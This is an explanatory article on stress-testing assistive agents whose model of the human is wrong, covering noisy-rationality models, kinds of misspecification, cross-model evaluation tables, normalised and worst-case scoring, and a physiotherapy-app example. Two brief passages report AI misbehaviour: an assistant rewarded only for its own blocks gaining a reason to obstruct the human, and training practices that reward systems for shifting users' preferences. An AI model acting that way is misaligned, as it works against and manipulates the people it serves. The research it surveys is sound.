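# Designing stress tests for assistive agents whose model of the human is wrong

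## How an assistant's model of a person can be wrong

An assistive agent, or assistant, is a program or robot that helps a person reach the person's own goal. To help, it must predict what the person will do, so its designers give it a human model, which specifies how likely the person is to take each action in each situation. Such models are always partly wrong. To stress-test an assistant, researchers change the person in a controlled way and measure how much the assistant still helps.

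A phone app encourages a man with an injured shoulder to do his physiotherapy exercises. Its designers assumed that he cares a lot about next month's recovery and skips sessions only because they are unpleasant, so the app offers him badges to make the sessions more bearable. In fact, he gives next month very little weight. Picturing his healed shoulder might motivate him, but the app never suggests it. In the patient model in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), unpleasant sessions and a low weight on the future can each lead to the same skipped session.

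The usual mathematics for such a case is the Markov decision process, a description of step-by-step choice. It lists the states a decision-maker can be in (how strong the shoulder is today) and the actions open to him (exercise or skip). Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and rewards put a number on how good or bad each step is. The last ingredient is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which he multiplies the value of a reward for each step it lies in the future. A rule for choosing actions is a policy, and the best policy has the highest expected value of

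r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ tomorrow's, and so on. Suppose that thirty daily sessions, starting today, each cost the patient 1 unit of discomfort, and that a healed shoulder on the day after the last one is worth 100. With γ = 0.95 the recovery is worth 21.5 units to him now and the sessions together cost 15.7, so he exercises. With γ = 0.8 the recovery is worth about 0.1 and the sessions cost 5.0, so he stays on the sofa. He wants the same shoulder in both cases.

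### Assistance as a problem for two players

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard formulation of a person and an assistant acting together, which later authors mostly call an assistance game. Both act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on parameters θ that only the human can see. The assistant has to infer θ from what the human does, while already helping.

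Training usually begins by fixing the human's policy. The best response to that policy is the assistant policy that earns the highest expected shared reward when paired with it. Because the human's policy is fixed, the assistant can treat the human as part of the environment, and the two-player problem becomes a one-player problem with some information hidden. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a building assistant for Minecraft this way. Each episode samples a goal house that only the human model can see. The human model and the assistant both place and break blocks, a correct move earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and the learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to raise the total. One part of the assistant's neural network learns to predict the hidden house, and another learns to predict the human's next action.

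Such an assistant learns what a person's actions mean only from its human model. Its policy is a best response to that model, so it may do badly with a person who behaves differently. In a two-player zero-sum game, an optimal strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, but cooperative games offer no such guarantee. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), whose test cases include an itch-scratching robot, describes collaborative policies as more brittle than competitive ones.

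A small example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, shows how bad the dependence can get. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the person wants one of two shapes, say A or B. At a certain point only a block at the side leads to A, while for B a side block and a top block serve equally well. The robot's human model is of someone who builds efficiently, as if alone. Such a builder places the side block for certain if she wants A and half the time if she wants B, so a robot that gave A probability b beforehand moves, on seeing the side block, to

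b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for shape A, it moves to 0.4, still favours B, and completes B. A top block would also have led to B. Whenever the robot starts below one third, no move available to the person at that point can get it to complete A. But a person who saw the robot going wrong might well choose a block to communicate with it, and a robot whose model of her allowed for that motive could use the information. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, the richer model identifies the goal in a single step. They also acknowledge a concern in earlier work that a robot that interprets actions as messages may be more sensitive to whether the user is sending any.

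### Noisy rationality

Most human models in this field are versions of one formula. A perfectly rational person would always take the best action, and nobody does, so the Boltzmann or "noisily rational" model makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including future rewards, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The parameter β controls how strongly the person favors higher-value actions. If exercising is worth 2 to the patient and skipping is worth 1, he exercises with probability 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3. At β = 0 he is equally likely to exercise or skip, and as β grows without limit, the probability that he exercises approaches 1.

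An assistant uses the formula in reverse, to infer values from choices. If the patient exercises on 27 days in 100 and β is 1, exercising must be worth about one unit less to him than skipping. The assistant cannot tell from the count of days whether this is because the discomfort is large or because future benefits count for little with him. It takes the answer from the rest of its model of the human, which may be wrong.

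The formula is convenient but often describes people poorly. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) points to decades of work in behavioural economics on systematic biases, such as short-sightedness and undue optimism, which are not random scatter around the best choice. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several human models with recordings of five people playing Minecraft. They used cross entropy, which is higher when a model gives less probability to what people actually did. A reward-maximising model that approximates Boltzmann choice scored 12.23, while a model trained to imitate the recordings scored 1.89. The reward-maximising model also built much faster than people, finishing 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for human subjects.

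### Kinds of misspecification

Misspecification is a difference between the assistant's model of a person and the actual person. The kind that looks mildest is a correct formula with a wrong number in it, such as a discount factor of 0.95 for someone whose actual discount factor is 0.8. The harm depends on which number is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analysed the step in which a program infers a person's rewards from behaviour. An error in β does no harm in this step because it only rescales the inferred rewards without changing their order. Any error in the discount factor, or in the transition probabilities the person is assumed to believe, removes the guarantee that the inferred rewards resemble the true ones.

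Let γ be a person's discount factor and Φ any function of the state. Adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the person's reward at every step does not change their behavior, because over a whole path, discounted by γ, these additions cancel except for a constant set by the starting state. They do not cancel for an observer who assumes a slightly different γ, and a large enough Φ makes the remainder arbitrarily large.

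This is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, and Hong and colleagues are more hopeful. They also construct tiny biases that ruin the inference, but they prove that the expected error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, provided that behaviour depends regularly on the reward parameters (roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises does not become more likely again as it rises further). In their experiments with grid mazes and a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate object that the regularity condition is opaque and that nobody has shown it to hold in typical cases. The two results are compatible, because an assistant that considers only a few plausible goals can make far smaller errors than one that considers every reward function, though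 only if the true goal is among those few.

The favorable result about β also assumes that the program sees the person's whole policy, but a working assistant sees only a few actions. Suppose it considers two goals equally likely, then observes an action that is worth one unit more than the alternative under the first goal and one unit less under the second. Its probability for the first goal rises to 73% if it assumes β = 1 and to 95% if it assumes β = 3, even though the action may have been a mistake.

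Sometimes the model lacks a state, a feature or a motive that matters to the person, so no choice of parameters would make it right. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who pushes a household robot's arm down because she wants cups carried close to the table. None of the robot's hypotheses about what she wants includes distance from the table, but a conventional learner will still pick whichever one fits the push best. The paper proposes that the robot estimate β along with the goal. If even the best hypothesis makes her look nearly random, the robot should doubt its list of hypotheses and give her push little weight. According to the paper, this method is limited because a rich set of hypotheses can nearly always explain one push as a familiar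 wish plus a little noise, and exposing the mistake would take much more input.

The model can also leave out a limit on the person's thinking. In a grid world from *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated human who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the reward at the bottom of the grid. An assistant that assumes this human is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the reward at the top cannot be much larger than the one at the bottom. Across the paper's environments, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

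People can also change while the assistant is helping them. The original assistance game cannot represent this because it defines θ as static. A person's ability can change quickly. In one simulated setting of *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), where a program decides which cases to hand to a human expert, the expert's accuracy falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps. Attitudes to the machine also change, at different speeds. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) studied automated driving and found that perceived risk typically changed fastest and trust slowest, and that people differed more in how persistent their perceived risk was than in how persistent their trust was. Trust may also depend on how well the assistant helped in the past. Participants in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) read logs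 of a simulated week with an assistant, and their trust fell after repeated misjudged help and did not necessarily return when the help improved. Because they judged a written record, the size of the effect in daily use is unknown.

People's goals also change, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists drift, learning, reflection and deliberate choice among the ways this happens. A questionnaire filled in at one sitting records only what a person wants at that time, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues for asking the same people again over time. The assistant itself may cause the change. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), several common training practices in effect reward a system for shifting what its users want.

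Two other problems can look like misspecification. The first is chance in the environment. If the patient exercises faithfully and his shoulder still gets worse, the error isn't in the human model, provided it gave the right probability that he would exercise. Bad luck averages out over many patients, whereas a wrong discount factor skews the assistant's help in the same direction every time. The second problem is an assistant that predicts the person perfectly but pursues the wrong goal. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding their assistant only for its own correct blocks, and warned that this could give it a reason to stop the human from building so it could place the blocks itself. A more accurate human model would only make such an assistant better at obstructing the person. Experimenters who want to study misspecification therefore keep the assistant's objective fixed and change the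 human.

### Why experiments begin with simulated humans

Real people are hard to change for an experiment. With a simulated human, a program that takes the person's place, the experimenter sets the discount factor and can lower it without changing anything else. She also knows the simulated human's true goal, so she can calculate how much an ideal helper would have achieved and compare the assistant with that. With a real person, she would have to infer the discount factor and the goal from behaviour, using a human model that may itself be wrong.

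Simulated people are also cheaper and safer to use than real ones. Most of these assistants are trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that needs enormous amounts of interaction. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) describe collecting that interaction from people as expensive, risky and often ethically constrained. Laidlaw and colleagues had 18 recorded episodes of people building houses, but with a human model they could run a thousand for a single row of results. Because a robot arm that fails in simulation injures nobody, He and colleagues search for failures there before deployment.

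These results show how an assistant performs with programs that simulate people, and Jiang and colleagues give reason to doubt that making the programs more lifelike would close the gap with real people. They trained robots for motorway driving and for taking objects from a person's hand, each against a range of human models, and scored the models on standard measures of how closely their movements matched recordings of people. The scores did not consistently predict which models produced good robots. The researchers also tested the robots with simulated humans, and even when they knew exactly how those humans would behave, training against different behaviours sometimes gave a better result.

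An assistant that succeeds in simulation can also succeed with real people. The Minecraft assistant, trained against a human model that combined imitation of real players with planning, reduced the number of building actions real participants needed. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. This evidence comes from one game, and the human model was built from recordings of people playing it. Lowering a simulated patient's discount factor tests how the app copes with impatience, but it doesn't show how many real patients are impatient or whether they delete the app because the badges embarrass them.

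## The cross-model test and how to score it

If a physiotherapy app does well with the simulated human it was trained on, that shows the training worked, but not how the app would do with somebody else. Researchers use a cross-model test to try to find out. They train a separate assistant on each of several human models, then pair every assistant with every model. The design goes back to research on spoken dialogue systems, programs that take bookings or answer enquiries in conversation.

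### The 2005 dialogue experiment

In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues objected to the usual practice of training a booking system on a simulated user and then testing it on the same one. They fitted three simulated users to the same 697 recorded conversations between 97 people and four booking systems. The simplest, the Bigram model, chooses a reply according to how often people gave that reply to the system's last move. The Levin model allows only conventional pairs of move and reply, such as a question and its answer. The Pietquin model adds a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction.

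The researchers used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, to train one strategy on each simulated user. Each strategy had to obtain and confirm four details of a flight (origin, destination, date and time). In the evaluation, a conversation earned 25 points for each detail obtained and 25 more for each one confirmed, and lost a point for every action the system took. The Bigram strategy was a success by the standards of the time, averaging 129.9 with its own simulated user, while the best of the four handcrafted systems had averaged 108.2 with real people.

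Then the researchers swapped the users. With the Pietquin user, the Bigram strategy averaged 62.9, far below the strategies trained on the two better models. With the Bigram user, all three strategies scored about the same, so testing on that user alone would not have shown that the Bigram strategy was bad.

The Bigram strategy failed with the Pietquin user because in many states it only mentioned a detail, without asking anything, and waited for a reply. The Bigram user often replied, because people in the recordings had replied to turns that contained such a mention. The Pietquin user usually said nothing, as most people do when they hear a correct detail repeated, so the system spent several turns trying again.

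All three strategies also opened by asking for all four details at once. This worked with every simulated user, though the researchers expected that real callers would be misunderstood more often or hang up. A cross-model test cannot expose a weakness that causes no problems with any simulated user in the set. As a partial check, Schatzmann and colleagues tested whether the recorded conversations that happened to resemble a learned strategy had scored higher. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin strategy, 0.21 for Levin and 0.16 for Bigram. These results are in the expected order, but they are weak evidence.

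Dialogue researchers kept the method. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) calls it cross-model evaluation, and treats a strategy's success with every simulated user as a sign that the one it trained on was diverse and realistic. The less the simulated users differ from each other, the weaker that inference is. It held up in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019), which tested six systems with each of six simulated users. The system with the best average success rate also did best with human judges.

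### Building the table

The experimenter starts with a training human and writes down everything that determines its behaviour, including its goal, the costs it feels, its discount factor and its beliefs about what actions do. She then creates each test human with a perturbation, a deliberate change to one or more of these entries. Someone else can repeat a perturbation described as "the discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.8", whereas "a less motivated user" could describe several different changes.

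Next she trains an assistant on each human in the set, and perhaps another on a mixture of them. She runs every assistant with every test human for many episodes and enters the mean scores in a table with a row for each assistant and a column for each human. On the diagonal, each assistant is paired with the human it trained on, so its model is correct, while in the other cells the model is wrong in a known way.

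The score must measure the same thing throughout the table. An app that leaves a very short-sighted man on the sofa may score well if the experimenter counts his discounted reward, but it will score badly if she counts the recovery of his shoulder. She has to choose the measure before she trains anything.

Even then, raw scores from different columns are not directly comparable, because some people are easier to work with than others. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, trained a robot car to merge in front of a simulated driver and then altered the driver. The robot scored higher with some altered drivers than with the original because they drove more slowly, which made merging easier. Those higher scores are not evidence that a wrong model improves merging. In the dialogue experiment, the fall from 129.9 to 62.9 likewise partly reflects a change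 of user, so the sound comparison is between 62.9 and the other strategies' scores with that same Pietquin user.

To compare columns, the experimenter needs two more numbers for each test human. The no-help baseline is what the human scores without any assistant. The oracle score is what the human achieves with an oracle assistant, which knows that human exactly. Then

normalised score = (score − no-help baseline) / (oracle score − no-help baseline)

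A score of 1 means the assistant gave all the help anyone could have given, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative score means the human would have been better off alone.

An invented example has two test humans, a patient one who gives the future a lot of weight and a myopic one. Designers trained assistant A on the patient human, B on the myopic one and C on a mixture. Normalised scores are in brackets.

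| | Patient human | Myopic human |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60 | 20 |
| Oracle | 90 | 60 |
| Assistant A | 90 (1.0) | 15 (−0.125) |
| Assistant B | 75 (0.5) | 60 (1.0) |
| Assistant C | 84 (0.8) | 52 (0.8) |

B gives the myopic human all of the possible help and the patient human only half, even though its raw score is higher with the patient human (75 against 60). A harms the myopic human, who does better with the app switched off.

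Research on cooperative games often leaves out the no-help baseline. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides an agent's score with a partner by the score of a second agent trained specially for that partner, and *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for testing agents with unfamiliar teammates, uses the same ratio. *ROTATE* (2025), which proposes a way to train such agents, sets the bottom of the scale at zero on the grounds that a poor teammate could always bring the team's score down to zero. A floor of zero is reasonable for ranking teammates but misleading for assistants, because people can usually manage something on their own. Assistant A leaves the myopic human worse off than no assistant would (15/60, or 0.25, against 20/60, or 0.33), yet a ratio of 0.25 looks like modest help. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) avoids this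 problem by reporting every cell as a gain or loss relative to no help.

The oracle score is a problem too, because researchers can only estimate it in all but the smallest tasks. *JaxAHT* trained a dedicated partner for most of its teammates, tried every partner with every teammate, and used the highest score for each teammate as its estimated upper limit. Some agents tested later beat these limits, so the paper raised them to the best scores observed. It suggests that an agent trained with many teammates learns skills that carry over, while one trained with a single awkward teammate may never make progress.

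An oracle score that is too low inflates every normalised score in its column. This doesn't change the order within the column, but it can change the order of the averages. In the example, with equal numbers of patient and myopic people, C averages 0.80 and B averages 0.75. If the best possible score with the patient human were really 110 instead of 90, C would average 0.64 and B would average 0.65.

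### Average, worst case and harm rate

Each assistant now has a normalised score for each test human. Which assistant is best depends on how one combines these scores across test humans.

| | Average, 90% patient | Average, 50% patient | Lowest raw score | Lowest normalised score | People harmed, 90% patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0.44 | 15 | −0.125 | 10% |
| B | 0.55 | 0.75 | 60 | 0.5 | 0% |
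| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 52 | 0.8 | 0% |

If 90% of people are patient, A has the best average even though it makes one person in ten worse off. A has the best average whenever more than about 82% of people are patient, B when fewer than 40% are, and C in between. An average therefore depends partly on an assumption about the population. Researchers commonly weight all the test humans equally, which is also an assumption about the population, and one they rarely check. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated care tasks such as feeding and scratching an itch, scores a robot by its plain mean reward over simulated humans it has not met. A robot's result then depends on how many of those humans are easy to serve.

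Worst-case scoring needs no population shares, but it does require a choice between raw and normalised scores, because the lowest raw score favours B and the lowest normalised score favours C. The lowest raw score has a defect here: it does not reflect how well the agent helps patient people. The myopic human cannot score above 60 even with the best help, and the patient human scores 60 without any, so the myopic human always sets the minimum.

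*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) compares the average score, the lowest raw score and the largest regret. Regret is the oracle score minus the actual score. Dividing regret by the room for improvement and subtracting the result from 1 gives the normalised score. In the example, the largest regrets are 45 for A, 15 for B and 8 for C.

In one experiment, agents learned to play three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. All the agents could meet the same nine partners, but each had a different objective. The agent trained for the best average score achieved it, with an average of 8.54 points and a lowest score of 2.00. The agent trained to raise its lowest score reached a minimum of 3.00, but its average was lower (7.69) and its largest regret was 9.00, compared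 with 3.79 for the agent trained to minimise regret. The agent trained to raise its lowest score mostly defected, and because its training had concentrated on a partner who always defects, it never learned how to play with a cooperative one.

Surprisingly, with 512 new partners whose behaviour was close to that of the original nine, the agent trained for the worst case also had the best average score, 8.34 against 8.07 for the agent trained for the average. In a cooking game with partners from a separate training run, the agent trained for the worst case again had the better average, 196 against 151. This suggests that preparing for the worst known partner can help with unknown partners, at least when they resemble the known ones. These results don't determine which score is right for a given product. Villin and colleagues recommend the lowest raw score where results below some threshold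 are unacceptable, as in surgery, and regret where the aim is to avoid doing much worse than one could have done.

The harm rate is the share of people who end up worse off than without the assistant. A mean score can hide some of this harm, because an assistant may help a test human in most episodes and hurt them in the rest. To find these cases, an experimenter can run each episode with and without the assistant, keeping the goal and random numbers the same, and count how often the assistant lowers the score. The harm rate isn't enough by itself, because an assistant that does nothing has a harm rate of zero, and because a trivial loss counts the same as a disaster. It works well as a limit, such as choosing the assistant with the best average among those that harm no more than 1% of people. Under that rule, C is the best choice in the example when 90% of people are patient.

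Some averages hide harm altogether. Wang and colleagues average only the middle half of an agent's scores, which makes the result statistically steadier. But if an assistant harms a fifth of the test humans and serves the rest well, the scores for those it harms all fall in the discarded bottom quarter.

### Choosing the perturbations

Most experimenters change one thing at a time so that they know what caused any failure, but they may then miss two changes that do damage only in combination. The man with the injured shoulder, from the earlier example, has thirty daily sessions and a recovery worth 100. The table gives the value of the recovery minus the burden of the sessions, as he sees it on the first day.

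| | Each session costs 1 | Each session costs 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.95 | +5.8 | +1.0 |
| Discount factor 0.94 | +1.6 | −2.7 |

He still exercises unprompted if the sessions get more unpleasant or if he becomes slightly less patient, but not if both happen. A designer who tested each change separately would conclude that an app for people who exercise unprompted is safe against either.

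The experimenter can measure such an effect by testing the assistant in all four cells. If its normalised score is 0.90 with the original human, 0.85 after each single change and 0.10 after both, the separate losses add up to a predicted score of 0.80, and the further loss of 0.70 comes from combining the changes. In *Assistax*, robots had difficulty with unfamiliar combinations of preferences about force, speed and repeated contact. They had much less difficulty when the training and test populations were similar.

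Testing only the combination is no better. In the experiment by Swamy and colleagues, the "panicking" driver has tighter limits on speed and steering changes, and also brakes to a halt when another car comes close behind. The results resembled those for a driver with the tighter limits alone. No driver had only the braking habit, so we can't tell whether the habit is harmless or the slow driving masked its effect.

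The number of combinations grows quickly. With six possible changes, testing them one at a time takes 7 simulated humans, including the original, and testing every combination takes 64. Testing all the single changes and pairs takes 22, which is often practical and would catch the shoulder exercise case.

The experimenter should also fix the size of each change before seeing any results, ideally using measurements of real people, and report the score at each size. Every assistant fails if the human changes enough, so otherwise a critic could keep lowering the discount factor until the assistant failed, and a developer could stop before it did.

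Comparing sizes across different kinds of change is harder, as a fall of 0.1 in the discount factor and a rise of 0.1 in discomfort have no common unit. Villin and colleagues measure changes in behaviour instead. They take the state in which two partners differ most and add up the differences between their action probabilities. If this distance is less than ε, then over T steps with a largest possible reward of r per step, an agent's total score with the two partners differs by less than

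ε T² r / 2

This puts all perturbations on one scale, but the guarantee is weak. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, ε is 0.5, T is 3 and r is 5, so the bound is 11.25 points, and no player can earn more than 15.

### People who need no help

Some test humans do as well alone as with an oracle, so calculating their normalised score would mean dividing by zero. Leaving them out raises the average and lowers the harm rate, because an assistant can only harm them. For example, an expert might score 95 with or without the oracle, but only 80 with a meddlesome app. Near-experts cause a related problem. If someone scores 94 alone and 95 with the oracle, an app that brings her down to 92 gets a normalised score of −2.0, which may dominate the average.

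The remedy is to keep such people in the harm rate and report their losses in raw points. Regret also still works as a measure, and is 15 points for the expert. If the experimenter must exclude anyone from the normalised average, she should choose whom to exclude using only the baseline and oracle scores, before she tests any assistant, and report how many she excluded. A simulated human whose result is the same whatever the assistant does can safely be left out of a worst-case comparison, because every assistant has zero regret with that human.

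Choosing tasks can create a similar bias. *JaxAHT* omits two kitchen layouts from its comparison of training methods because Wang and colleagues had found that the methods scored similarly on them. Omitting them saves computing time when the goal is to rank methods, but it makes the choice of method look more important than it is across all the layouts.

### Repeating the training

Two runs of trial-and-error training that differ only in their seed, the number that starts the random sequence, can produce assistants of different quality, so a difference between two cells may reflect a lucky run. More test episodes don't solve this, since they only measure the same assistant more precisely. The 2018 dialogue study trained five strategies on each simulated user, tested them on 1,000 conversations, and reported both the best result and the average. The average is fairer because the best result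 tends to improve as more strategies are trained.

Chance matters most in worst-case scoring. Suppose an assistant is equally good with twenty test humans and each measured score has a random error of about 0.1. The lowest of the twenty scores will on average be about 0.19 too low, so an assistant looks worse simply because it was tested with more test humans. The experimenter can correct for this by finding the worst test human in one set of runs and measuring the score with that human in a fresh set.

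If the simulated human is a trained network, its seed also matters. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) distinguishes between partners from an agent's own training run and partners produced by other training methods, and also measures how much results vary with the partner's seed. Two networks that learned together may share a private convention, such as always passing on the left, so a high score on the diagonal may reflect only that convention.

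Designers also adjust settings such as the learning rate. If they choose these settings by looking at the final results table, they are using the test humans for training. *JaxAHT* tried up to 140 combinations of settings for each method and task, chose among them using a separate group of teammates, and only then ran the final comparison with five seeds.

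## Changing costs and discounting

Two of the easiest things to change in a simulated human are how unpleasant a task feels and how little the person cares about the future, because each is a single number. They are also easy to mistake for each other. Nofshin and colleagues studied both in what they call frictionful tasks. These tasks, such as physiotherapy, taking medication on schedule and finishing an online course, demand long effort and bring a reward only at the end.

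### A chain of progress

Their human model is a line of states that runs from no progress to the goal, such as a healed shoulder. Each day the person either does the exercises or skips them. Exercising carries a burden, which is a negative reward, and may move him one state forward. Skipping avoids the burden, but he may lose progress or disengage, which means quitting for good. He gets a large reward for reaching the goal and a small one for quitting. He knows all these numbers and always chooses the best action given them, so if he never exercises, it is because his discount factor or his burden makes skipping the better choice.

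The assistant observes his progress and whether he exercised, but it has to estimate his parameters. Each day it can do nothing, raise his discount factor (e.g. by guiding him to imagine the future vividly) or lower his burden (e.g. with a badge). The effect of an intervention lasts only that day, but he plans as if it were permanent.

The model is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the person is k steps from the goal, the goal reward is G, the burden is b (a negative number), and a session moves him forward with probability p. Pursuing the goal to the end is then worth

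V(k) = G qᵏ + b (1 − qᵏ) / (1 − γ), where q = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The first term is the goal reward, multiplied by q for each remaining step. The second is the discounted burden of all the sessions along the way. If some sessions achieve nothing, q is smaller than γ because the goal takes longer to reach. The person exercises whenever V(k) exceeds the value of not exercising.

Let every session succeed, so that q = γ, and let the goal be worth 10 and quitting 0. To someone with a discount factor of 0.9 and a burden of −1 who is six steps away, the goal is worth 5.31 now and the sessions cost 4.69, so he exercises. At seven steps the figures are 4.78 and 5.22, and he doesn't. The table gives the greatest distance from which he and two other men will exercise, alone and with each kind of help. (The model caps the discount factor at 1.)

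| | Without help | Burden lowered by 0.9 | Discount factor raised by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9, burden −1 | 6 | 22 | 9 |
| Impatient man: discount factor 0.5, burden −1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Man in pain: discount factor 0.9, burden −3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best way to help anyone in this family has three windows. Far from the goal, the assistant does nothing, because no intervention would get the person moving, or because he would need so many that their total penalty would exceed what his recovery is worth to the assistant. In the middle, it intervenes every day. Close to the goal, it stops, because he carries on by himself. If interventions carry a small penalty, the assistant helping the impatient man waits while he is six or more steps away. At five steps it lowers his burden, at four and three it uses whichever intervention has the smaller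 penalty, and at two or fewer it leaves him alone.

### High cost or impatience

Without intervention, the impatient man and the man in pain behave identically. Each exercises if he is within two steps of the goal and otherwise stays on the sofa, so an app couldn't tell them apart even after watching them for another year. Many other combinations of discount factor and burden produce the same behaviour. If the goal is worth 10, a person with a discount factor of 0.5 behaves this way when the burden is between about 0.7 and 1.7 in size, and a person with a discount factor of 0.7 does so when it is between 1.6 and 2.9. The range continues to rise with the discount factor.

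Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this identification problem, in which several reward functions explain the same behaviour, as a foundational challenge shared by economics and machine learning. Ankile, Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering User Types*, mapped the problem for simulated users of health apps. They varied two traits, the discount factor and the user's confidence that his actions will work, and marked which combinations led to the same behaviour. In one grid world, with a small reward nearby and a bigger one further away, behaviour depended on the discount factor and hardly at all on confidence, so an observer could tell patient users from impatient ones but not confident users from doubtful ones. They suggest that an app should start a new user with interventions on the trait that affects behaviour more. This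 is sensible for a whole population, but it would not settle the present case, where both traits matter and the man's behaviour still has more than one explanation.

The app needs to tell the two men apart because they need different help. Lowering the burden by 0.9 gets the impatient man to act from five steps away, but the man in pain from only three. There is also a limit to how much more patience would help the man in pain. Even if he gave the future full weight, the burden of four sessions would total 12, and the goal is worth 10.

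An app risks more by mistaking the impatient man for the one in pain than by making the opposite mistake. In the experiments of Nofshin and colleagues, the assistant earns 1 when the person reaches the goal and loses 50 when he quits. It also loses 1 on a day when it intervenes and 0.5 on any other day. If it takes the man in pain for an impatient one, it intervenes uselessly when he is five and four steps from the goal, which wastes half a point a day. If it takes the impatient man for one in pain, it leaves him alone at those distances, where it could have moved him, and risks losing 50. Under these rewards and penalties, an uncertain assistant should try to help. They leave out the possibility that futile prompts annoy people into quitting, which would make the choice closer.

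An app's attempts to help also give it evidence about the person. If a man four steps away starts exercising when the app lowers his burden by 0.9, he is the impatient one. The reduction of 0.4 that Nofshin and colleagues used is too small to tell the two men apart, since it would get both to exercise from three steps away and neither from four. Their other intervention, raising the discount factor by 0.3, does separate them at four steps. The task is harder for an app that doesn't know how strong its interventions are, because a weak badge and a heavy burden can produce the same lack of response. The assistant in the experiments did have to estimate these strengths, but they were the same for every simulated person.

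The app could instead measure impatience outside the task. Psychologists do this by asking people whether they would prefer some sum now or $100 after a certain number of days, varying the sum and the delay. *Step-DAD* (2025) trains a program to choose 20 such questions, each based on the answers so far, and revises the program's strategy partway through. Someone who gives patient answers and still skips his exercises probably finds them very unpleasant. This inference depends on people discounting money and shoulder pain in much the same way, which an experimenter would have to check.

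### When a wrong model gives the right help

A chain of states is a simplified model of a patient, and Nofshin and colleagues ask when the simplification matters. They call two human models equivalent if the best assistant policy for one is also the best for the other, after matching up their states and actions. Equivalent models can differ in the rewards they assign to the person, and even in what they predict the person will do next.

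The main theorem is that if the best help for a person has the three-window form, then some setting of the chain's parameters leads to exactly that help, however complicated the person is. The proof uses the fact that the assistant's best policy depends on the person only through three distances: how far from the goal he will exercise unaided, with a raised discount factor, and with a lowered burden. The chain has enough adjustable parameters to reproduce any three such distances. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a burden of −1, for instance, every goal reward between 6 and 14 makes the unaided distance exactly two steps. The strength of each intervention then determines how much it extends that distance.

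The theorem covers several kinds of people. A person might become less likely to quit as recovery gets closer. He might have several ways of dropping out, such as a new injury or a loss of motivation, any of which can end the programme immediately. He might also judge his recovery by both joint strength and everyday tasks, as long as the two combine into a single distance from the goal. The theorem even covers someone on whom the interventions backfire. The assistant's best option is then not to intervene, and it would do the same for a person on whom its interventions had no effect.

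The theorem guarantees that a suitable setting of the chain exists, but not that the assistant will find it. In the experiments, the assistant drew candidate settings at random and kept the one that made the observed behaviour most probable. But the setting that best explains a person's behaviour may not lead to the right help. For the two men who exercise from two steps away, two explanations fit equally well but call for different help.

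### The robustness experiments

Nofshin and colleagues used simulation to study people the theorem doesn't cover. They tested 12 departures from the chain, each at a low and a high level. For each case, they sampled 200 simulated people, and the assistant worked with each person for 15 episodes, which could end in recovery or quitting. Nine of the departures add noise to one of the person's parameters by redrawing it at every step from a range around that person's average. The score is the assistant's reward in the sixth episode. The table compares an assistant that plans with the chain to the best of five alternatives, which include two general learning methods and two fixed policies that always give the same intervention.

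| Departure from the chain | Low: chain | Low: best rival | High: chain | High: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the burden | −14.47 | −14.43 | −35.96 | −33.43 |
| Noise in the goal reward | −5.53 | −14.76 | −6.90 | −14.66 |
| Noise in the discount factor | −7.75 | −15.83 | −20.70 | −21.19 |
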